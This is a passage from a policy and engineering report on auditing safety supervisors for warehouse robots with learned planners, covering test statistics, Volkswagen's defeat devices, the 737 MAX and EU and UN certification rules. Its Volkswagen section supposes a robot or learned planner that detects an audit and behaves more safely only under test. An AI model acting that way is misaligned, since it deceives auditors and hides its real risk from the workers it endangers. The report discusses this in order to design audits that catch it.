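The manufacturer will probably want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. But a supervisor whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. If the fixes achieve nothing and the count may restart after every miss, its chance of passing rises to 40% over ten attempts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. A strict auditor would require 47,400 demands in total, including at least 30,000 without a miss on the corrected version.

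Salako and Muhammad also show how much the amount of testing needed depends on what the assessor believes about the failure rate beforehand. In their method, the assessor states this belief and updates it with the test results. In one example, the assessor wants to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who initially considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 with one. If the assessor commits to only a few rough probabilities and interprets them as unfavourably as possible, the figures rise to 46,861 and 52,320. The starting belief affects the figures in this example far more than the failure does, so a manufacturer who submits such a calculation has to justify that belief.

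One robot's planner would take about 342 years to produce 30,000 unsafe commands. On a test track, the auditor can replace the planner with a program that drives the robot at obstacles. If each run takes two minutes, 30,000 runs take 1,000 hours, or ten 10-hour days with ten robots.

### Which demands count

The calculation is valid only if test demands occur with the same probabilities as demands in real operation, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calls matching the operational profile. For the robot, the auditor should draw test situations from records of the planner's unsafe commands. A trial fleet of 100 robots would produce about 8,800 such records a year.

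Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two sets of probabilities be identical, because a single missing input can invalidate the estimate. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's records don't contain that combination, since maintenance is not normal use. If it occurs occasionally in a customer's plant, the software will fail there despite its excellent record. The same objection applies when a robot manufacturer submits three million accident-free hours from other warehouses.

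The demands must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that wrongly assuming independence can make a result extremely optimistic. Repeated runs with the same clothes add little evidence, as do repeated camera frames of the same person. If the dummies wear only 100 different sets of clothes, up to 3% of all clothing could still be invisible to the sensor, even after 30,000 runs without a miss. The auditor should therefore add a worst-case test with a target that reflects less light than any clothing people wear in the warehouse.

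Auditors must also detect every failure. In a warehouse, a missed demand often has no consequences because the person steps aside, so a record without accidents can still include missed demands. On the test track, an external instrument has to measure every stop.

Hidden conditions are the hardest to rule out. Ladkin and Littlewood recount how a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. An auditor can test the robot the same way, by removing the warehouse network, the time signal and every other service that its supervisor supposedly does not need.

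### Simulated demands

A simulator can run millions of demands overnight, but the results are evidence about the real robot only to the extent that someone has checked the simulator against it. If the simulated distance sensor always detects black clothing but the real one sometimes misses it, the simulation will not show that failure, however many demands it runs.

To validate the simulator, the auditor can draw 300 situations at random and run each one both in simulation and on the track. If the results agree every time, the Rule of Three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of situations in which they would differ. The real supervisor might fail in all of those, and 1% is 100 times the robot's limit of 1 in 10,000. Unless the manufacturer has another argument that the simulator is accurate, using simulated demands to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 comparisons,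 and the track tests from those comparisons would be enough without the simulator.

Simulation is still good for finding failures. The auditor can search millions of simulated situations for those where the robot stops with the least room to spare, then repeat them on the track. Feeding recorded data from real sensors into the real supervisor also helps, because then only the robot's movement is simulated, and braking is much easier to model than laser light reflecting off a wet coat.

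### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when a test was under way and turned on the full emissions controls only then. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

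Regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds so that anyone could repeat the test fairly. One American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine software and found that it used measurements such as time and distance travelled to recognise a standard test. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, also lists steering wheel position and air pressure. A simpler defeat device, in the Fiat 500X, relied on a timer.

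Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406. They consider such software nearly impossible to discover with a test that measures only exhaust emissions.

A robot could detect an audit from an unfamiliar floor plan, a missing network or an open service port, and its supervisor could then brake earlier than usual. The planner might also behave differently without anyone intending it, because an empty test hall is easier to cross than a busy aisle. The audit would then underestimate how often the planner issues unsafe commands in normal use.

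Reading the code is the first defence. The supervisor's program is short enough for the auditor to list every input it uses, and it has no legitimate need for the date, the robot's location or the name of the network. Reading the supervisor's code would not reveal a planner that drives more carefully under test, so the auditor also needs other methods.

The limits should stay public, but the auditor should draw the speeds, loads, temperatures and length of each test at random and not announce them in advance. A fact sheet from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2019) describes a similar method for catching defeat devices in cars, which varies the test conditions step by step on the road and in the laboratory. For the two cars in its example, small changes in temperature led to what it calls alarming increases in emissions, and the cars' behaviour also changed with the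 length of the test and how they were prepared for it. The robot should face the same demand after five minutes and after nine hours, with and without a network connection.

A manufacturer who supplies the test robots can pick those with the best brakes or load special software. The auditor should therefore buy some robots through a dealer under another name and compare their software with the approved file.

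*Comparison with field data.* Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, helped expose Volkswagen's deception by measuring exhaust on the road with portable instruments. The robot's log records its speed and distance at every stop, so the auditor can check whether full-speed stops in warehouses also begin at 3.4 metres. The auditor should compare the planner's error rate too. If the planner issues 0.03 unsafe commands an hour in warehouses instead of 0.01, the supervisor can miss no more than 1 demand in 30,000, and 30,000 clean test demands are no longer enough.

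In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose collecting data on accidents and near misses in a public repository. An auditor of warehouse robots could use this data to compare manufacturers and notice one whose robots often hit something but rarely record a near miss.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave wrong readings, which triggered an automatic function called MCAS. MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Like a safety supervisor, it overrode the people in control when a measurement crossed a limit, but it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

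In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and moved the tail by up to about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told investigators they did not.

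The FAA had also delegated much of the review to Boeing employees who approved designs on its behalf. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, published in a US House committee's final report, 39% of the respondents with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

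Some delegation is unavoidable, because the manufacturer's engineers know the machine best and no authority can check every part. The FAA's mistake was to delegate so much that it could no longer tell which parts needed its own attention. For a robot, the regulator or its auditor should always review the supervisor as a whole, from sensor to brakes. The manufacturer's employees who check parts of it on the regulator's behalf need a way to report pressure without going through their managers.

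Late changes need a firm rule because they can look harmless. Suppose the robot's manufacturer raises the top speed from 2 to 2.5 metres per second shortly before approval. The robot now needs 2.2 metres to stop, and a person walking towards it covers 2.3 metres in that time. The supervisor should therefore brake at 4.5 metres, so the approved distance of 3.4 metres is more than a metre too short. The application should list every value that the proofs and tests rely on, and a change to any of them should automatically reopen the audit. Before signing the certificate, the auditor compares the final product's program and settings with those that passed the tests.

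### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare nine auditing systems, eight in the United States and one in the EU. They divide an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it, and ask who does each part.

| System | Who audits | Public staff for auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | Public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts | About 1,800 |
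| Medical devices | A public body assesses products directly | About 1,200 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | Public bodies judge the evidence, and operators help collect it | About 40 |
| Radio devices | Private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body checks the auditors | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Private firms do most of the work | Under 30 |

These staff numbers are rough estimates and depend on the size of the industry. An industry with $25 billion in revenue would need 1,250 to 2,000 people at nuclear cybersecurity's staffing ratio. The figure for company accounts covers only staff at the US securities regulator, not those at the separate board that inspects audit firms.

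Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, claims are expensive to check and the information is sensitive. Private auditors are more common where there are many products to test and the tests are routine. Stein and colleagues describe existing systems but did not measure which works best. Aviation ranks near the top for public involvement, yet the FAA failed to keep track of MCAS.

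An auditor's incentives depend on who can hire them again. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company to be lenient because they want its next contract. Auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to be careful, although some also sell consulting services to the companies they audit. Stein and colleagues accept company-chosen auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

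Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a field experiment on environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment made the three changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed, but a regulator can adopt all of them.

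A mixed system seems best for warehouse robots. Manufacturers would pay a fee into a fund, and the regulator would pick an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms and repeat a few of the tests itself. Private laboratories can handle the braking tests, which are easy to standardise. A public body or an auditor it appoints should direct the tamper tests, because their results would help an attacker. The same body or auditor should also judge any learned component, because there is no settled method for doing so yet.

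### Findings that stop certification

Falco and colleagues want audit rules that a system either meets or fails, which leaves less room for negotiation. For each failure, the auditor can ask whether the robot would still meet its safety claims if the manufacturer never fixed the problem. If it would not, certification has to wait.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A hazard has no safeguard, or a safety claim has no evidence | Stop |
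| The brakes, sensor or delays are worse than the proof assumes | Stop |
| The program in the robot differs from the independent build | Stop |
| A fault leaves the motor running | Stop |
| The robot misses a demand and nobody can explain why | Stop |
| An attacker of the stated strength can bypass the supervisor | Stop |
| The robot behaves differently under test and at work | Stop, and investigate possible deception |
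| The brakes are too weak on wet floors only | Certify for dry floors, if the robot itself enforces the restriction |
| Needless stops slightly exceed the limit | Certify a limited number of robots, and set a date for a new trial |
| The manual contains an error that does not affect safety | Fix within a month |
| Log entries reach the outside server late but complete | Fix in the next release |

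Each finding that the manufacturer may fix later needs a deadline and a named person responsible for the fix. If the deadline passes without a fix, the certificate should lapse automatically. Otherwise the regulator has to justify withdrawing a product that is already in use, and the manufacturer has little reason to hurry.

Several small findings can add up to a serious one. A late log entry, a missing seal number and an unrecorded visit by a technician are each trivial, but together they could hide a change to the stopping distance. The auditor should therefore review all the minor findings together before deciding.

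### An audit plan for the warehouse robot

Entries marked "est." are estimates that a regulator would have to confirm or replace. The durations are estimates too.

| Activity | Sample | Pass criterion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of claims | All 14 documents in the application | Every claim has evidence, and every hazard has a safeguard | 2 weeks |
| Braking measurements | 60 stops on each of 5 robots (est.), with full loads and worn brakes | Weakest stop at least 2.2 m/s² (est.) | 1 week |
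| Sensor measurements | 1,000 readings (est.) of dark, shiny and narrow objects | No error above 0.1 metres | 1 week |
| Proofs | Every proof, then 20 deliberate errors in the program (est.) | All proofs succeed, and each error makes one fail | 1 week |
| Independent build | One build, compared with 5 robots bought through a dealer (est.) | Identical programs and approved settings | 1 week |
| Fault injection | 5 faults, 60 times each (est.), at random moments | No contact, and a standstill within 1.2 seconds | 1 week |
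| Random demands | 30,000 on the test track, with 10 robots (est.) | No miss | 3 weeks |
| Tamper tests | The standard attempts, 4 weeks in a laboratory (est.) and a day with a technician | No successful attack that scores below 20 points | 5 weeks |
| Workplace trial | 100 eight-hour robot shifts in 5 warehouses (est.) | At most 83 needless stops | 4 weeks |
| Field inspection | 300 randomly chosen robots | No altered or disabled supervisor | 6 weeks, after the first deliveries |
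| Decision | All findings | No finding that stops certification | 2 weeks |

The limit of 83 needless stops allows for chance. If staff averaged exactly one needless stop per shift, 100 shifts would produce 83 or fewer only about 5% of the time. The braking criterion is 10% above the value in the proof, to leave room for wear. Five robots are too few to reveal a rare manufacturing defect, so the robot's own check of its brakes at every stop remains essential.

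The field inspection, which supplements daily attestation, comes after the first deliveries, so the first certificate should be provisional.

A supervisor that misses 1 demand in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still fail a test of 30,000 demands with no permitted misses about one time in four. A test with 47,400 demands and one permitted miss gives the same protection against a bad supervisor and would reject this supervisor only about one time in twelve. The longer test takes nearly 60% more time, and the manufacturer would still have to explain any miss. The regulator can allow either test, but the manufacturer must choose before the first demand, because choosing after a miss would make a bad supervisor more likely to pass.

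## Writing the audit into certification rules

A manufacturer can ignore the audit plan for the warehouse robot unless a law, a standard or a contract requires it. For machines sold in the EU, the main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Machines already on the market by then may stay on sale under the old rules.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

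The technical duties are in Annex III, where Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, covers tampering. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to this software, such as the robot's service port, needs the same protection. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed. It must also collect evidence of every intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. If a technician shortens the stopping distance for the shift manager, the robot must record the change even if the technician used the correct password.

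Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. After that, neither operators nor the machine may alter settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard. The prohibition therefore applies to a learned planner that overwrites the stopping distance. The control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and no hardware fault or error in its logic may lead to a hazard.

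The same section requires the machine to log interventions and each version of safety software loaded after sale, and these entries must remain available for five years after the upload. If the machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and works with varying autonomy, its safety software must also record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data are kept for one year.

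The robot's supervisor would make about 631 million decisions in a year of continuous running. At eight bytes each, a record of them would take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. But the Regulation does not specify how detailed the record must be, so a manufacturer might store only the occasions when the supervisor braked, which would leave out every demand that the supervisor missed.

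Other provisions help an auditor. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass. Users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment they need to do so. National authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

### What the Regulation leaves open

The Regulation requires adequate protection without stating how strong an attacker the machine must resist. A robot manufacturer could argue that a password on the service port is adequate, and an authority that disagreed would have no specified attacker strength to cite. The EU's tachograph rules, by contrast, require resistance to the highest grade of attacker. It is also unclear whether a robot's owner counts as a "third party" under the Regulation. The ban on hazardous changes by operators does cover the shift manager, but it doesn't state how much effort the protection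 must withstand either.

A cybersecurity certificate can partly fill this gap. If a machine has a certificate under a recognised EU scheme, authorities must presume that the machine meets sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 as far as the certificate covers them. The EU's first scheme, adopted in 2024, uses Common Criteria, which assesses products against attackers of a specified level of capability.

The Regulation does not require a proof either, or set a maximum failure rate. Taken literally, the rule that logic errors must not lead to hazards is stricter than any integrity target, but a manufacturer could try to use a few dozen tests to show that it complies. Under Annex III, the state of the art may also prevent a manufacturer from meeting every objective, in which case the design must come as close as possible.

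The Regulation requires the records only for showing an authority that the machine complies, when that authority makes a reasoned request. It does not give access to an auditor working for a customer or to a workers' representative, and it does not require the manufacturer to use the records to measure how often the planner issues unsafe commands.

In practice, many of these questions will be settled by harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine following it meets the requirements it covers. A standards committee can therefore decide what "adequate" means for most manufacturers.

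### Who needs an outside assessment

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the rules. The manufacturer can sometimes do this alone, but otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation designated under EU law to carry out third-party assessments. Article 25 determines which procedure applies, based on two lists in Annex I.

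Products in Part A always need a notified body. It can examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check each machine individually. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". It also includes machines with such a system built in, but for these the notified body has to assess only that system.

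Part B includes "logic units to ensure safety functions", which describes a conventional supervisor sold as a separate product. Its manufacturer may carry out the assessment alone, even if the supervisor monitors a learned controller. To do so, the manufacturer must follow harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can issue when standards are missing). These must be specific to logic units and cover all the relevant requirements. If they cover reliability but not protection against corruption, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

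The warehouse robot probably faces even less scrutiny. The Regulation defines a safety component as something a company places on the market independently, but the robot's manufacturer builds the supervisor into its own product. Annex I also has no category for mobile robots. Part A explicitly covers built-in learned systems, but the entry for logic units in Part B does not explicitly cover built-in units. On this reading, the manufacturer assesses the whole robot itself, whether or not it follows harmonised standards.

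| Product | Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a built-in conventional supervisor | Not listed | Manufacturer |
| Conventional supervisor sold separately | Part B | Manufacturer if standards cover every requirement, otherwise a notified body |
| Sensor for detecting people, sold separately | Part B | Same as above |
| Supervisor that keeps learning, sold separately | Part A | Notified body |
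| Robot with such a supervisor built in | Part A | Notified body, for the learned system only |
| Robot whose supervisor uses a network that no longer learns | Unclear | Notified body, to be safe |

The last row is unclear because "self-evolving" is not among the 38 terms defined in Article 3 of the Regulation. A manufacturer could argue that a camera network trained in the factory and then frozen does not evolve. But a frozen network can miss a person in an unusual coat, just as one that is still learning can, so a regulator should treat both alike.

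The manufacturer's risk assessment must also not rely on the planner to protect people. If it describes the planner as avoiding pedestrians and the supervisor as only a backup, the planner itself may be performing a safety function.

Requiring outside assessment of every supervisor that monitors a learned controller would need a change to Annex I. The Commission can add a category to Part A if the products present a serious inherent risk and, for example, no harmonised standards cover them or the methods for assessing their risk are uncertain. Both conditions could apply to these supervisors.

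### The Digital Omnibus

Learned safety components in machines were also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, before the Act's duties for them took effect, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different part of the Act's product list. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in that part.

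The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. A learned supervisor may therefore have to meet only the existing Annex III for about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

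During this period, manufacturers can gain the same presumption of conformity by following the AI Act's harmonised standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available yet. In May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

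Industry argues that the change is needed because two overlapping laws would make a manufacturer do the same work twice. EUROGIP expects that a manufacturer will no longer have to assess a learned component under one law and the complete machine under another. However, the AI Act already allowed a manufacturer to cover both laws in the machinery procedure, which weakens this argument. The complaint about two sets of definitions and standards is more convincing, since even "safety component" means different things in the two laws.

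A trade union could reply that workers have lost detailed, binding rules in exchange for a promise. The European Parliament or the Council can still block the Commission's new requirements, and any delay will prolong the gap. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, the change came with little warning and was contentious for a long time.

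For the warehouse robot, a narrower definition in the Omnibus may matter more than the delay. An AI system now counts as fulfilling a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that only optimise performance. The robot's planner would probably fall outside the definition, and its supervisor contains no AI. The new requirements may never apply to a conventional supervisor watching a learned planner, in which case nobody would have to report a doubling of the planner's unsafe commands.

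### The UN regulation on automated driving

The rules for self-driving vehicles concentrate on the manufacturer's argument and organisation. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected this to take roughly a month.

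The forum also approved a parallel text for countries under a different agreement, including the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country then decides whether to add this text to its own law.

Both texts require a safety case, also called an assurance case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, calls it the text's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must connect its claims to evidence and show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. After approval, it must monitor the vehicles' performance and report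 on it.

Two of these duties would improve the rules for machines. Reporting after approval would show whether the robot's demand rate has changed. Manufacturers would also have to show that their simulators are credible, as the UN rules require. Under the current machine rules, a robot manufacturer could submit a million simulated stops without comparing any of them with real ones.

"Unreasonable" risk still has no numerical threshold, though, and well-run procedures do not show that a particular robot brakes in time. The UK listed inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185 in a paper dated 30 September 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. They include requirements with no provision for assessing them and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore pass every assessment while a requirement went unchecked.

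Another problem, which Japan raised in October, is that it is hard to see how an end-to-end system reaches a decision or to find the cause of an accident, because a single AI model performs the whole driving task. A vehicle with such a system may have no separate supervisor to audit. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and then considering whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

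### Positive train control

Positive train control is a safety supervisor that monitors a train's driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not act in time. The US Congress made it mandatory on many lines in 2008, after a collision between a commuter train and a freight train in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people.

The federal rules require the system to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains passing over a switch in the wrong position. The railroad chooses the technology and submits a safety plan that includes a list of hazards, a risk assessment and verification results. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) must certify the system before the railroad can put it into service.

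The FRA requires an independent assessment only if it considers one necessary. The assessor must be independent of the system's supplier but works for the railroad. Having the railroad pay the assessor is better than having the supplier pay, because the railroad has to use the system after buying it, but a railroad facing a legal deadline also wants quick approval.

The rules do prescribe some methods. For instance, wireless messages must carry cryptographic protection against forgery, since ordinary tests would not show whether an attacker could fake a signal. The railroad must also have contracts requiring its suppliers to notify it immediately of safety-critical software patches.

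Congress originally set a deadline of the end of 2015, but the railroads did not finish until the end of 2020. Even a simply stated requirement can take many years to meet, especially when equipment from different companies has to work together. A regulator should therefore allow time for trials before a requirement for supervisors takes effect.

### Prescribing methods or outcomes

A certification rule can specify what the manufacturer must do, such as "prove the braking rule in a theorem prover" (a method rule), or what the robot must achieve, such as "miss at most 1 demand in 10,000" (an outcome rule).

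Method rules are easier to follow and enforce. A small firm knows what to buy, and an inspector can check whether the firm did the work. But a manufacturer can follow the method and still get a dangerous result, for example by assuming the wrong braking strength in a proof. Methods also become outdated. A rule written in 2023 that required engineers to write every proof by hand would now prohibit AI-written proofs that a checker accepts.

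Outcome rules leave room for better methods and keep attention on the harm. But they need a regulator who can judge unfamiliar evidence, and the FAA's failure to keep track of MCAS shows how much can go wrong without one. Some outcomes are also impossible to measure directly; for example, nobody can count the attacks a supervisor will face over the next ten years. Authorities may add details to an outcome rule anyway. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China is basing its national regulation on the global text for automated driving but adding more detailed provisions.

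Either kind of rule costs small firms more per machine. The robot's audit plan takes 21 weeks of work before the first deliveries. If this work cost €500,000, an invented figure, it would add €50 to the price of each robot for a firm that sells 10,000, and €10,000 for a firm that sells 50. Under the Machinery Regulation, notified bodies must consider the needs of smaller firms when setting fees, but a discount would not offset a difference this large.

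Sharing a supervisor would help much more. A supplier could have one supervisor audited for a range of speeds and braking strengths, then sell it to many robot manufacturers. Each manufacturer would only have to show that its robot stays within that range, that the supervisor is correctly installed, and that nothing can bypass it.

The UK and its vehicle approval agency are exploring a similar idea for automated driving systems. In their paper, they expect separate approval to avoid repeated assessments, but they warn that a supplier may withhold information from the vehicle manufacturer and that legal responsibility may be unclear. For robots, the supplier should have to disclose all the assumptions in its proof so that the robot manufacturer can check them.

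The regulator should mostly specify outcomes, such as the maximum miss rate, the limit on needless stops and the strength of attacker the supervisor must withstand, and let the manufacturer choose the tools. It should prescribe a method only where a test cannot show the outcome or where auditors need comparable evidence. For example, it can require a machine-checked proof without naming the prover. For learned perception, where no such proof is possible, it should require statistical tests.

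### Model clauses

The clauses below use the warehouse robot's numbers, which a regulator would replace for other machines. Each clause has its own evidence, to avoid the mismatch the UK found in the driving regulation.

| Subject | Clause | Evidence that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | While moving, the robot must not touch a person or object ahead under the stated conditions. The supervisor may miss at most 1 demand in 10,000, and the robot may have at most one dangerous event per million hours. Needless stops may average at most one per eight-hour shift. | Specification dated before the design, 30,000 test demands without a miss, measured demand rate, hardware failure calculation and workplace trial |
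| Proof and assumptions | The manufacturer must prove that the braking rule prevents contact and that the program follows the rule. It must list every assumption and what upholds it in the real robot. | Proofs that the auditor can rerun and that fail after deliberate errors, with a measurement or runtime check for each assumption |
| Attacker strength | No attack that scores below 20 points on the Common Criteria scale may alter, disable or bypass the supervisor. Owners and technicians count as attackers. | Scores for attacks on the program, settings, sensors, cables and motor, and a report by independent testers |
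| Auditor access | The manufacturer must provide the source code, build settings, proofs, test records and planner logs. The auditor may choose the test robots and buy others anonymously. | An independent build identical to the program in the purchased robots, and a signed list of everything provided |
| Field checks | Each robot must report its software and settings daily. Owners must admit inspectors without notice. | Complete daily reports, and 300 randomly chosen robots with no altered or disabled supervisor |
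| Incident reports | The manufacturer must report each dangerous event within three days, even if nobody was hurt. Every three months, it must report the demand rate and the number of needless stops. | Reports that match raw logs from robots chosen by the auditor |
| Withdrawal of approval | After an unexplained dangerous event, the regulator must stop new deliveries and limit existing robots to 0.5 m/s. It must withdraw approval if the fleet exceeds its annual limit of dangerous events or the manufacturer conceals one. | Proof of the cause, a corrected version that passes the reopened audit, and a demonstration that the speed limit reaches every robot |

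The annual limit on dangerous events has to allow for chance. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night works 876,000 hours a year, so at the target rate it would average 0.88 dangerous events. Four or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 80, so a limit of three is reasonable. For 10,000 robots, the average is 88 and a similarly strict limit is about 110, far below the 300 we would get by multiplying the smaller fleet's limit by 100. Before signing the rule, the regulator should ask whether 88 dangerous events a year are acceptable, even if most of them would hurt nobody.

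Reports of dangerous events come too late to prevent the first one, so the regulator should also collect warning signs. The European Commission presented research on such signs for automated vehicles in October 2026, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The warehouse robot's equivalent is the distance left after each emergency stop. If that distance shrinks from month to month, the brakes or the sensor may be getting worse.

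The speed limit in the last clause lets the regulator act before anyone knows the cause. If the only option were to ban the whole fleet, the regulator might hesitate for weeks, and some owners would keep the robots running anyway. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed a related rule for automated driving that would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

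An EU country cannot add all these clauses to its own law, because it may not obstruct the sale of machines that comply with the Machinery Regulation. The clauses on the claim, the proof and the attacker belong in a harmonised standard or, if the standards bodies fail to deliver one, in common specifications. National law can protect workers while they use a machine, as long as it does not require changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation. A country could therefore introduce workplace inspections on its own. A customer can put all seven clauses into a purchase contract today, replacing the withdrawal of approval with a right to return the robots.

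### Which changes reopen the audit

The Machinery Regulation's rule for changes after sale does not suit a planner that gets a new version every few weeks. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must repeat the conformity assessment, except for private users who modify their own machine. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary. A planner update that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it doubles the number of unsafe commands.

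The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover hazards from the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine, which may include some updates. But nobody can predict in 2027 how often a planner trained in 2030 will drive at people. The approval should therefore list the changes that reopen the audit:

| Change | What the auditor repeats | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New planner version | Rate and kinds of unsafe commands, and needless stops | Proofs, build and tamper tests, if the update cannot reach the supervisor |
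| New distance sensor | Claims, error and delay measurements, shared-cause analysis, tests of the code that reads the sensor, fault injection, random demands, needless stops, and tamper tests of the sensor | Proof of the braking rule, if the new values are within its limits |
| New brakes | Claims, braking measurements, hardware failure calculation and fault injection | Proofs, if the weakest stop is still at least 2.2 m/s² |
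| New supervisor program | Proofs, build, fault injection, random demands, and any tamper tests the change could affect | Measurements of the brakes and sensor |
| Longer stopping distance | Needless stops | Everything else |
| Higher top speed | The whole audit, starting with the claims | Nothing, until the auditor has checked it against the new speed |
| New kind of workplace | Operating conditions, sensor measurements, unsafe commands and workplace trial | Proofs and build |

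Repeating 30,000 random demands takes three weeks, which would discourage small corrections to the supervisor's program. The auditor can accept the earlier results if the manufacturer proves that the new program gives the same output at the same time as the old one for every input. This would cover a tidier version of the same calculation, but not a change to the braking rule.

If a new planner issues twice as many unsafe commands, the supervisor's permitted miss rate halves to 1 in 20,000. Showing that the supervisor meets this limit takes 60,000 test demands without a miss, twice as many as the original audit required. The manufacturer can run the additional 30,000 or go back to the old planner.

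A short trial can detect such an increase. At the old rate, 100 robots running the new planner for 100 hours would issue about 100 unsafe commands, and would exceed 120 only about 2% of the time. If the rate had doubled, they would issue about 200. The supervisor stays active during the trial, so at its permitted miss rate even 200 unsafe commands would lead to only 0.02 dangerous events on average. The manufacturer should still start with a few robots, in case the new planner is much worse than expected.

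A new planner may make different mistakes, which can raise the supervisor's miss rate even if the number of unsafe commands stays the same. Suppose the supervisor misses 1 in 200 people in very dark clothing and nobody else. If 1% of the old planner's unsafe commands involve such people, the supervisor misses 0.5 demands in 10,000. If the new planner raises this share to 4%, the supervisor misses 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. The auditor should compare the clothing, lighting, speeds and directions in the new records with those in the original test. If they differ, the supervisor has to be tested on a new sample of demands.

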